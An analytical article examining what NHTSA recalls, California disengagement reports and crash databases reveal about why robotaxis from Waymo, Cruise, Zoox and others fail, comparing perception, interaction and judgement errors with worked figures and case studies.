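| April 2023 | Cruise | Mispredicted articulated buses and tractor-trailers | Judgement | Interaction |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Tried to move to the roadside after a crash | Perception | Judgement |
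| Mid-2024 | Waymo | Hit a utility pole | Perception | – |
| August 2024 | Cruise | Braked when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind | Interaction | Perception or judgement |
| March 2025 | Zoox | Braked hard unexpectedly | Interaction | Perception |
| April 2025 | Zoox | Mispredicted a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped | Interaction | – |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Hit gates and chains | Perception | Judgement |
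| May 2025 | Zoox | Could lose track of a person lying beside the car | Perception | – |
| December 2025 | Waymo | Moved off while a school bus's signals were active | Interaction | Judgement |
| December 2025 | Zoox | Crossed lane lines near junctions | Judgement | Perception |
| May 2026 | Waymo | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater | Judgement | – |
| June 2026 | Waymo | Drove into freeway construction zones | Perception | Judgement |
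| July 2026 | Zoox | Could fail to detect heavy smoke | Perception | – |
| August 2026 | Avride | Changed lanes or merged without yielding | Interaction | Perception or judgement |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Drove into closed freeway lanes | Perception | Judgement |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Interaction | Perception or judgement |

The count leaves out two other recalls from this period. NHTSA's chart includes one by Pony.ai but doesn't describe the defect. The other is by Waymo. According to VehicleSafetyRecalls, Waymo had six recalls between 2024 and June 2026, covering about 13,057 vehicles. Five of them are in the table, and subtracting their vehicles leaves 444 for the sixth, an earlier recall from 2024.

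### What the count supports

Perception and interaction tie at seven recalls each, or 41% of the 17, and judgement has three. But only six of the 17 have a firm label. Moving the 11 doubtful ones to their other possible classes changes the result a great deal:

| Class | Most plausible count | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Interaction | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Judgement | 3 | 1 | 11 |

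Perception or judgement could account for most of the 17 recalls. Interaction could account for at most eight, even if every doubtful case that could be an interaction failure is counted as one. The total could reach ten of 19 only if the two uncounted recalls were both interaction failures too. The recalls therefore give little support to the view that dealing with people is the main unsolved problem, though they don't rule out that it is as large a problem as perception.

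The recalls give even less support to Brooks's version of that view, which is about pedestrians, gestures and local customs. Most of the seven interaction recalls involve predicting how other road users will move. Only the school bus and hand-signal recalls involve someone deliberately telling traffic what to do, and no recall on the list involves a car that misread a pedestrian at a crossing.

The mix also differs between companies. Of Waymo's seven recalls in the table, four are perception failures, two are interaction failures and one is a judgement failure. The other companies' ten include five interaction failures and three perception failures. But Waymo's larger share of perception failures depends on three doubtful cases, the recalls for gates and chains, construction zones and closed lanes. If all three were judgement failures, Waymo would have one perception recall, for the pole,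 and four judgement recalls.

Counting recalls also gives one flooded road the same weight as Zoox's 62 lane crossings. Waymo's seven recalls involve about 55 known events, if each school bus citation counts as one. Counting events instead would put judgement well ahead, almost entirely because Zoox, with 332 vehicles, logged its lane crossings carefully.

The list also depends on what companies and NHTSA agree to call a safety defect. Zoox told the agency that, in its preliminary view, neither of the two braking problems behind its March 2025 recall was a defect, because their severity and likelihood were both low. It filed the recall anyway, "in light of NHTSA's position". Nobody is likely to press for a recall of cars that wait too long at a four-way stop, even if they badly misread the other drivers. Recalls therefore tend to leave out the failures that the people-first view has the most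 evidence for.

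## What disengagement reports show

A test driver can take over for problems far too small to justify a recall, such as when the car is drifting, has misjudged a cyclist or is about to do something the driver doesn't like. California's disengagement reports therefore cover thousands of events a year, and the company describes the cause of each in its own words.

The US Department of Transportation has made the most detailed recent attempt to sort those causes. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed all 14,778 reports that companies filed for 2022 and 2023. They assigned each distinct description by hand to one of seven categories, six for parts of the driving system and one for outside factors.

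| Category | Share of reports with a known cause | Most common specific causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% | Wrong estimate of what another road user would do (24%) |
| Planning | 21% | Motion planning (9%), failure to yield (8%) |
| System | 17% | Hardware (9%), software (6%) |
| Perception | 17% | Inaccurate object detection (12%) |
| Control | 11% | Lane keeping (5%) |
| Localisation | 9% | Map that did not match the road (7%) |
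| Outside factors | 1% | Other people's bad driving, obstacles, roadworks |

These are the study's summary figures, which differ from its detailed tables by about a percentage point in places. Cars mispredicted other road users twice as often as they detected objects inaccurately. This seems to suggest that people are the main problem, but that conclusion depends on which categories count as interaction and which companies filed the reports.

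### Recounting the same reports

If interaction means only other people getting in the way, it accounts for at most 1% of the study's disengagements. That is the share attributed to outside factors, which also include roadworks and obstacles. Adding prediction errors, at 24%, brings interaction to 25%. Adding failures to yield, at 8%, would bring it to 33%, but those are hard to classify. A car may fail to yield because it misjudged what the other driver wanted, never detected the other car, or planned badly despite a correct forecast.

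Perception accounts for 17 of the 100, or 26 if localisation is included. Khan and colleagues list "lane detection issue" under both, which is a reason to combine them. But a car can detect everything around it and still go wrong because its map is out of date, which is a reason to count them separately.

So interaction leads perception by 25 to 17, or trails it by 25 to 26 if localisation errors count as perception. The lead also disappears if a few of the prediction errors began as perception errors. Uber's software, for example, forecast Elaine Herzberg's path wrongly because it kept changing its classification of her. If five of the 24 prediction errors began that way, perception would lead by 22 to 20 even without the localisation errors. The reports seldom describe what the car had detected, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many did.

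There is also a choice about what to count. Only 542 of the descriptions, about 4% of the number of reports, were distinct, because companies filed the same wording again and again. The study's yearly figures make it possible to count each distinct description once instead:

| What counts | Share of reports | Share of distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction: outside factors only | 1% | 11% |
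| Interaction: outside factors and prediction | 25% | 22% |
| Perception alone | 17% | 15% |
| Perception and localisation | 26% | 19% |

Outside factors rise from 1% of reports to 11% of distinct descriptions, probably because companies seldom reuse the same wording when they describe other people's mistakes. Neither method is clearly better, since counting reports gives most weight to the companies that filed the most, and counting descriptions to those that varied their wording. In 2023 Bosch alone wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions, most of them about control.

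### Apple's test cars

Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. It gave up its car project in 2024 without running a robotaxi service.

Prediction errors accounted for 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023. That is about 1,500 of the 1,534 prediction errors that all companies reported in 2022, and about 1,900 of the 1,980 in 2023. Apple therefore reported roughly 97% of the errors in the study's largest category. Prediction errors made up only about 2% of the other companies' reports.

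Apple's share of planning errors fell from 32% to 8% while its share of prediction errors rose. This shift is at least as likely to reflect a change of wording as cars that became worse at forecasting and better at planning within a year. A bad forecast usually produces a bad plan, so a company can truthfully report either error. Khan and colleagues noticed that, between the two years, companies changed the prompts their safety drivers used to describe disengagements.

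Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 2023 descriptions by topic. More than half of the reports fell into one group, and Ward attributed 1,926 of those to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. These are probably mostly the same reports that make up Apple's total for prediction errors, since the two numbers are so close. Khan and colleagues counted them as prediction failures, while Ward concluded that cars need better decision-making.

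Khan and colleagues compared five companies, and their profiles have little in common:

| Company | Reports in 2022 | Largest category in 2022 | Reports in 2023 | Largest category in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5,982 | Planning, 32% | 3,194 | Prediction, 60% |
| aiMotive | 680 | Perception, 41% | 708 | Perception, 85% |
| Waymo | 163 | Control, 54% | 212 | Control, 51% |
| Motional | 135 | System, 90% | 593 | System, 95% |
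| Zoox | 21 | Prediction, 52% | 4 | Prediction and outside factors, 50% each |

Waymo's reports matter most here because it is the largest American operator. Perception accounted for 45% of its 2022 reports and control for nearly all the rest, so almost none were attributed to prediction or other people. Perception's share fell to 25% in 2023. At Zoox, by contrast, prediction and outside factors accounted for 17 of 21 reports in 2022 and all four in 2023, but 25 reports are too few to show much.

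Waymo's figures don't settle the matter either, because "control" may include failures with other causes. In an earlier year its most common explanation, given for 19 of 63 disengagements, was that the car had made an "unwanted maneuver", according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. That doesn't identify the cause, since a car might edge out in front of a cyclist because it failed to detect her or because it expected her to stop. Of the other 44, Waymo attributed 16 to perception, five to wrong predictions of other people's behaviour, one to a reckless road user, and the rest to hardware or software.

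### Why other studies disagree

California never gave companies a list of causes to choose from, so researchers have had to invent their own categories, as Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, point out. Studies of different years have produced very different rankings:

| Reports studied | Largest categories | Where other people appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2018 | Planning 35%, software and hardware 26%, perception 21% | Environment and other road users, 12% |
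| 2019 to 2022 | Operator takeover 39%, planning 17% | Environment and other road users, 16% |
| 2021 | World model 50%, motion plan 43% | No separate category |
| 2022 and 2023 | Prediction 24%, planning 21% | Prediction, 24%, and outside factors, 1% |

Boggs, Arvin and Khattak carried out the study of 2014 to 2018, which Khan and colleagues summarise. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements in that period, but the researchers analysed only 5,731, fewer than 4%. They left out about 147,000 reports from two companies that gave "operator takeover" as the cause of every human takeover. Their category for other road users also includes bad weather, faded lane markings, debris, roadworks and emergency vehicles, so people account for an unknown part of the 12%. The study has no category for prediction, so a disengagement caused by misjudging what a cyclist would do could have been classified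 under planning or perception.

The 2021 study, which Khan and colleagues also summarise, has the opposite problem, because its 50% figure for "world model" failures combines perception errors with prediction errors, which need separating. The category covers everything the software works out about its surroundings, including its own position, the map, nearby objects and where those objects will go next, so it includes both missed pedestrians and mispredicted ones. Misread traffic lights fall under a separate category for traffic rules, which accounts for 6%. These percentages exclude technical faults, unclear causes and cases where the car correctly handed over control, which together made up 31% of disengagements. The researchers found a similar pattern in more than 10 hours of road-test videos, so the result doesn't rest only on the companies' wording.

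Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, classified 39,273 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022. The largest category, with 15,155 cases, is "operator takeover", which describes who acted rather than what went wrong. Planning accounts for 28% of the remaining cases, environment and other road users for 26%, control for 26% and perception for 16%. The environment category also includes weather and road surface, so other road users account for only part of its 26%. The sample also represents robotaxis poorly, because Toyota Research Institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61% of the reports, while Waymo, Cruise and Zoox together filed about 4%.

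Researchers can disagree even about a single event, as an older study shows. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues examined 5,328 disengagements from 2014 to 2016 and attributed 64% of them to the machine-learning systems that handle perception and decisions. They describe a Waymo prototype that signalled a right turn, stopped at a junction and then crept forward so its software could assess the crossing traffic. The driver behind, who had also stopped, thought the Waymo was starting its turn, moved off and ran into the back of it.

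In its report, Waymo blamed "a recklessly behaving road user", which would make the cause an outside factor. Banerjee and colleagues blamed the car's perception system for not assessing the junction in time. Under the sorting test used for the recalls, the crash could count as a perception failure, because the car would not have needed to creep if it had a complete picture of the crossing traffic. It could also count as an interaction failure, because the driver behind would probably have waited if the car had made its intentions clear.

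### Why drivers take over

Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023. Companies told them to take over if they had any doubt, so many reports describe something the driver feared rather than something the car did. In the Munich field test, an expert who reviewed the recordings judged a fifth of the takeovers unnecessary, but California's reports include no such review.

Few disengagements come close to a crash. Song and colleagues cite an analysis of reports from 2014 to 2017 that found one crash for every 178 disengagements. A takeover may have prevented a crash in some of the other disengagements, but there is no reliable way to tell which from the reports.

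Companies also used different rules for what to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and left out cases where the simulation showed no harm. This makes sense for a safety report, but it removes a lot of the evidence about awkward encounters. Suppose a Waymo and another car both stop at a junction, then keep starting and stopping together until the safety driver takes over. In the simulation, the cars would probably resolve the stand-off after another ten seconds without a crash, so Waymo would not report the event to the state.

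Such an event might not have qualified anyway, because it involved neither a technical failure nor a danger. Waymo's 2016 report lists "improving ride comfort or smoothing traffic flow" among the other reasons for manual control, and ending a stand-off at a junction smooths traffic flow. The hesitation that Brown and Pelikan describe could therefore be common in testing but almost absent from the reports.

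Khan and colleagues began with seven things a driving system must do, including communicating and interacting with other road users. They dropped that category because the descriptions in the reports contained too little information to fill it. When a report did involve other people, the researchers had to infer what had happened between those people and the car. A narrow reading of the study therefore gives a low count for interaction partly because of what companies asked their drivers to write down.

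The standard wording can also be vague about perception. In one description that Ward reproduces, a driver took over because the car was too close to the edge of its lane. The root cause is given as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could cover almost any cause.

Repetition can also make the classification look more reliable than it is. Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could sort the 2023 descriptions using examples from 2022. The best model matched the human labels for 95% of reports, but for at most 78% of distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher because the model correctly labeled a few phrases that appear in many reports. Classifying just one or two of Apple's standard phrases differently could also change the study's ranking of causes.

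### The missing miles

Of the more than 9 million test miles in the last set of reports, 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly paper. Nobody sat behind the wheel on those miles, so they could not include the precautionary takeovers that dominate the older data. A single total for testing therefore combines two kinds of driving that produce disengagements in different ways.

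The larger gap is commercial service, because driving under a deployment permit was exempt from disengagement reporting. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The disengagement reports exclude whatever part of this it drove under its deployment permit, although this is the driving that residents and passengers experience.

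The causes of failure in testing may not carry over to commercial service, because companies fix the faults they encounter most often before they remove the safety driver. If detection errors prove easier to fix than misread intentions, interaction will account for more of the failures that remain. Perception will account for more if companies solve the common interactions first and keep encountering unusual objects, and the test data are consistent with either outcome.

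### What California collects now

California approved the replacement rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that other measures were more closely tied to safety, and the DMV agreed. The monthly reports that began in August therefore do not continue the old series.

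The nearest equivalent to a disengagement report is the report on system failures, which leaves out takeovers by drivers who were merely nervous. Companies also lose some discretion, because they must report every such failure regardless of what their simulations predict.

The new form gives companies a standard list of causes, but it does little to separate perception from interaction. Under the California DMV's rules, the causes are software issues, hardware issues, the actions of other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. The list doesn't include perception or prediction. If a car misjudges a cyclist who swerves around a pothole, the company could reasonably choose "software issue" or "actions of other road users". The company must also add a description in plain language, which may make the choice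 clearer.

Disengagement reports may omit some interaction failures entirely. A car that waits 11 seconds beside a family who have waved it on may be working as its engineers intended. If nothing has malfunctioned, the company has no system failure to report, even if the car has badly misinterpreted the situation.

The hard-braking reports could provide more evidence about perception. Companies can name the trigger as another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object or "no recognized object". Many reports of "no recognized object" would suggest phantom braking. But braking for a pedestrian could be a sensible response or the result of a bad forecast of the pedestrian's movements, and the department dropped a proposal that companies describe everything that contributed to each event, accepting that this would be burdensome.

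The department can still require up to 30 seconds of sensor data after a system failure, including camera footage that marks the objects the car was tracking. That footage would often show whether the car had detected a person it failed to yield to, though a company can ask to keep it confidential.

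## What crash databases show

Crash reports record actual events, whereas disengagement reports mostly record what a safety driver feared might happen. People often take crash reports to show that robotaxis rarely make serious mistakes, because other people cause most of their crashes. If that is right, neither perception failures nor interaction failures cause much harm on the road.

The most detailed support for this reading comes from *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Its reporter reviewed 78 crashes between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so such a crash happened at most once every 1.3 million miles.

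| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hit the Waymo from behind | 48 | 62% |
| Someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 | 15% |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 | 15% |
| Nobody touched the Waymo | 2 | 3% |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 | 5% |

Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 13 others the Waymo was moving, in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, in four it had stopped for a passenger, and in one a speeding car ran into a line of stopped traffic. One of the crashes from other directions looks deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again.

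Understanding AI's earlier article *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports much the same result for the previous six months. It covers 45 crashes, 41 of which involved a driving mistake. Other people seemed mostly or wholly responsible for 37 of those. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a front wheel coming off, not by its software.

But a car can fail without being at fault for a crash. If a Waymo stops for a pedestrian who is only chatting at the kerb, and the driver behind runs into it, that driver is probably at fault, but the Waymo misjudged what the pedestrian intended to do. One of the four unclear cases is similar. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo turning right stopped within a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist approaching from the pavement. The cyclist entered the crosswalk against a red light, hit the side of the car and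 went to hospital with minor injuries. The car had detected the cyclist, and the two might have missed each other if it had kept moving. A Zoox had a very similar crash with someone on a scooter.

### Hitting and being hit

NHTSA staff have sorted a much larger set of crashes, including minor ones. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, of which 1,437 involved cars and other light vehicles. Rear-end crashes made up 31% of those. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) gives more detail from the same data.

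| Crash type | Crashes | Other vehicle hit the automated car | Automated car did the hitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 97% | 3% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 94% | 6% |
| Backing | 201 | 95% | 5% |
| Forward impact, no other driver | 144 | – | 100% |

The automated car was therefore the striking vehicle in about 184 of these crashes, and 144 of those were forward impacts. Of the forward impacts, 77% involved stationary or other objects, 15% pedestrians or animals, and 8% parked vehicles. The objects included fallen debris, speed bumps, hanging chains and automatic gate arms. In one case, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

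When automated cars hit something, it is usually an object rather than a person, which seems to point to failures of perception or judgement more than of interaction. But the categories exaggerate this, because forward impacts involve no other driver and so exclude cases where the car misread one. Many of these impacts were also trivial, because companies then had to report almost any contact. Espeland cautions that the figures are descriptive and makes no claims about safety.

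To filter out trivial crashes, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%). They then asked whether the automated car was the main contributor to those 159 crashes, and answered yes or maybe for 23 (14%).

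Twenty of the 159 crashes involved a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or someone on a scooter or similar device. The automated car was a likely or possible main contributor to six of these (30%), compared with 17 of the other 139 (12%). Other people's mistakes therefore explain crashes between vehicles better than crashes with people outside vehicles. But twenty crashes are too few to establish much, and it is seldom clear from the narratives whether the car failed to detect the person or misjudged what they would do.

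### Crash rates by type

Measuring how common a type of crash is requires mileage, because its share of all crashes can rise even as it becomes rarer, if other types fall more. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

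Waymo compares its own record over 271.3 million miles with what it would expect of human drivers in the same places. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type:

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
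| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent study that does not rely on mileage, found a similar pattern when it compared the mix of driverless crashes from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human drivers' crashes.

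This is some evidence against the view that interaction with people is the main unsolved problem. Turning left through traffic requires predicting what other drivers will do, so a car that predicted badly should crash often on these turns. Waymo's cars may predict other drivers well enough, or they may wait until they no longer need to. Crash rates would be the same in either case.

The pedestrian figures fit the perception view just as poorly. The cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles, or one every 39 million, which would be unlikely if they regularly failed to detect people. Some failures may be missing from the count, though, because the pedestrian jumped back and avoided a crash.

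How much safer the cars are depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. Waymo's benchmark implies a human rate of about 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study is about a fifth as high, at about 0.05 police-reported cyclist crashes per million miles. Waymo's nine cyclist crashes come to 0.033 per million miles, which is 86% below its own benchmark but only about 34% below the IIHS rate. For pedestrians, the reduction is 93% against Waymo's benchmark and 69% against the IIHS rate.

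Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer than the IIHS rate. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, while the IIHS rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk or cycle. Still, the advantage for cyclists is much less certain than it looks when given as a single percentage. Teoh and colleagues found three police-reportable cyclist crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the margin of error is wide enough that the cars could be much better or much worse than human drivers.

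Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole improvement, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

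Neither comparison includes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its car, such as the one that happened after a Waymo stopped on a San Francisco freeway in October 2025.

### Does braking invite rear-end crashes?

Front-to-rear crashes are now Waymo's most common type of injury crash. They account for nearly half of its roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. If the cars brake when other drivers don't expect it, that braking is partly the cause of some of these crashes.

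Whether the car behind hits a robotaxi can depend on how hard the robotaxi brakes. Suppose the two cars are travelling at 25 mph, 10 metres apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared. If the robotaxi brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the driver needs a gap of about 7 metres and stops in time. If the robotaxi also brakes at 6, the driver needs about 17 metres and hits it. The driver was following too closely, but many people do, and they avoid a crash as long as the car in front slows as they expect.

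According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, Missy Cummings examined more than 200 crashes involving three driverless car companies over two years and found that in nearly half, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. She suspects that phantom braking caused many of them. An earlier study of test vehicles, *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, supports her concern. Other drivers hit those vehicles from behind 17.2 times per million miles, nearly five times the rate of 3.6 for human drivers whom researchers had recorded in everyday driving. The gap was narrower for urban driving alone.

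The recent rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Even so, other drivers don't seem unusually likely to hit Waymo's cars. The older study also counted minor bumps that would never be reported to the police, and robotaxis may still get more of those.

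These rates also explain why the rear-end figures are so lopsided. In a two-car rear-end crash between human drivers, one car hits and the other is hit, so the two roles are equally common. Jang found that in crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. That ratio alone could mean that the cars rarely hit others or that their driving makes others more likely to hit them. Waymo's mileage data suggest that the first is the main reason, because the rate at which its cars hit others has fallen much further than the rate at which others hit them.

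A 40% reduction doesn't clear the braking, however. A car that never braked without good reason might have achieved 60%, and nobody knows what the right figure would be. Several other findings bear on the question:

- Wiacek reports that 78% of the driverless cars hit from behind had already stopped, 13% were moving slowly at a steady speed and 9% were slowing down. But a car that stopped abruptly two seconds earlier counts as stopped, and one slowing for a red light counts as slowing.
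- Jang looked for signs of a braking problem and found none, because driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. In fact they were less likely (52% against 65%). That is weak reassurance, since a driver caught out by sudden braking would often hit a car that was still moving.
- Teoh and colleagues judged the automated car a likely or possible main contributor to seven of 53 rear-end crashes, although it did the hitting in only three. In at least four, therefore, they thought it might have been mainly responsible for a crash in which it had not run into anyone.

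Individual reports give varied reasons for braking. In one of the 78 serious crashes, a Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". If there was no such vehicle, this was a perception failure. In another, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and a vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A cat had caused a pile-up in the same city the previous May. The cars detected real animals, so if they braked too hard for the traffic behind them, these were judgement failures.

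The data probably include interaction failures too. In the earlier set of 45 crashes, seven drivers ran into the back of a moving Waymo, and in five of those cases the Waymo was going less than 3 mph just before an intersection. Some of those Waymos may have been coming to a halt, and others may have been creeping forward to check the crossing traffic. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that was creeping forward in this way when the driver behind ran into it.

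Unnecessary braking therefore probably contributes to a minority of rear-end crashes. In the later review, 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes happened at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would usually have stopped too. The reports rarely explain why the Waymo was slowing in the other 24, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were due to perception, interaction or judgement.

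### Doors

A robotaxi also has to deal with the people inside it. Three of the 45 serious crashes in the earlier review happened when a passenger opened a door into the path of a bicycle or scooter. Two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries.

Understanding AI does not count these as failures of the driving software, since the passenger opened the door. Some could still be interaction failures under the test used to sort the recalls. Waymo's cars have a "safe exit" feature that plays a chime when someone is approaching. If the car detects a cyclist and the passenger gets out anyway, the car has perceived the danger but failed to communicate it. The chime may be too quiet, and one rider complained that it sounds much like the car's other notifications. A human taxi driver would shout "Wait, bike!", which is hard to confuse with a routine reminder.

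The warning could also fail for other reasons. A cyclist who sued Waymo over a crash in February 2025 said the passengers had heard no alert, which Waymo denied. If the car had not detected the cyclist, that would be a perception failure. The cyclist also said the car had parked illegally, and choosing a bad place to stop is closer to a judgement failure. Uber has faced a similar lawsuit, so the problem comes partly from carrying passengers, not just from automation.

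Some less serious crashes also involve doors. Espeland quotes two reports in which a passenger opened a rear door on the traffic side and a passing car hit it. Wiacek reports that nearly a quarter of the driverless cars that other vehicles sideswiped were picking up passengers, although not all of those crashes involved a door.

In one door case, in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Two years earlier, a Cruise robotaxi had moved off with a woman underneath it, and Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of that. Staying still protects someone lying under the car but not someone with a wheel on his foot,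 so the car needs to detect where the person is, or to have someone who can find out quickly.

### The child in Santa Monica

Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might plausibly have been to blame. The car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car.

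At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign beside a school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right, which suggests that she had nearly crossed its path. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

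Waymo says the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit her, and that a human driver could not have braked as quickly. This may well be true, but it concerns only what happened after she appeared. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. If the car had still been going 15 mph, it would probably have stopped in time. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, in this case 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is only 225, braking from the same point would have been enough to stop the car.

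The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was drop-off time, and a line of cars hid the other side of the road. If a careful driver would have been going more slowly in those conditions, this was a judgement failure, because the car had enough information to expect children before it detected this one. It was not an interaction failure, because the car had no chance to predict what she would do before she came into view. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

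### Who writes the reports

Nearly everything outsiders know about these crashes comes from the companies' own narratives. To measure how much this reliance can affect conclusions, Jang had a language model read the narratives and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The crash forms also record which part of each vehicle made contact, and those records indicate that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes. The model gave the same answer for only seven of them, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Anyone who judges responsibility from the same narratives, as the newsletter did, could make the same mistake.

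The narratives are also incomplete. When an airbag deployed, at least 18% of the narratives did not mention it, and when the form named a police agency, at least 46% did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of the narratives they read, and some companies had removed the text entirely.

Waymo's American competitors are even harder to assess because they don't publish their mileage. Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility reported two, counting cars with a safety driver. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver had fallen asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. In one Zoox crash, the car braked because an oncoming vehicle waiting to turn left "accelerated abruptly", and another vehicle rear-ended it. Without mileage, these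 seven crashes can't show whether either company has more trouble with people than Waymo does.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it redacts the narratives from its reports. The public record therefore can't show whether its camera-only robotaxis miss more people and objects than cars with lidar do.

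## What happens when cars stop and nobody crashes

Robotaxis may handle stopping worse than anything else, although most bad stops never appear in crash data. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes and concluded that the cars' own mistakes almost always involved too much caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long.

### Why the cars stop

When the software can't determine what to do, a driverless car generally stops and requests help from remote staff, as Koopman explains in Fortune (2025). On a quiet street this makes sense, because a wrong move at 25 mph could kill someone, while a needless stop usually delays the drivers behind by a few seconds. Stopping is much more dangerous on a fast road, and much more disruptive if an ambulance needs the lane or dozens of cars stop at once.

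On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had not cleared that car for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV joining the freeway tried to get around it too and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

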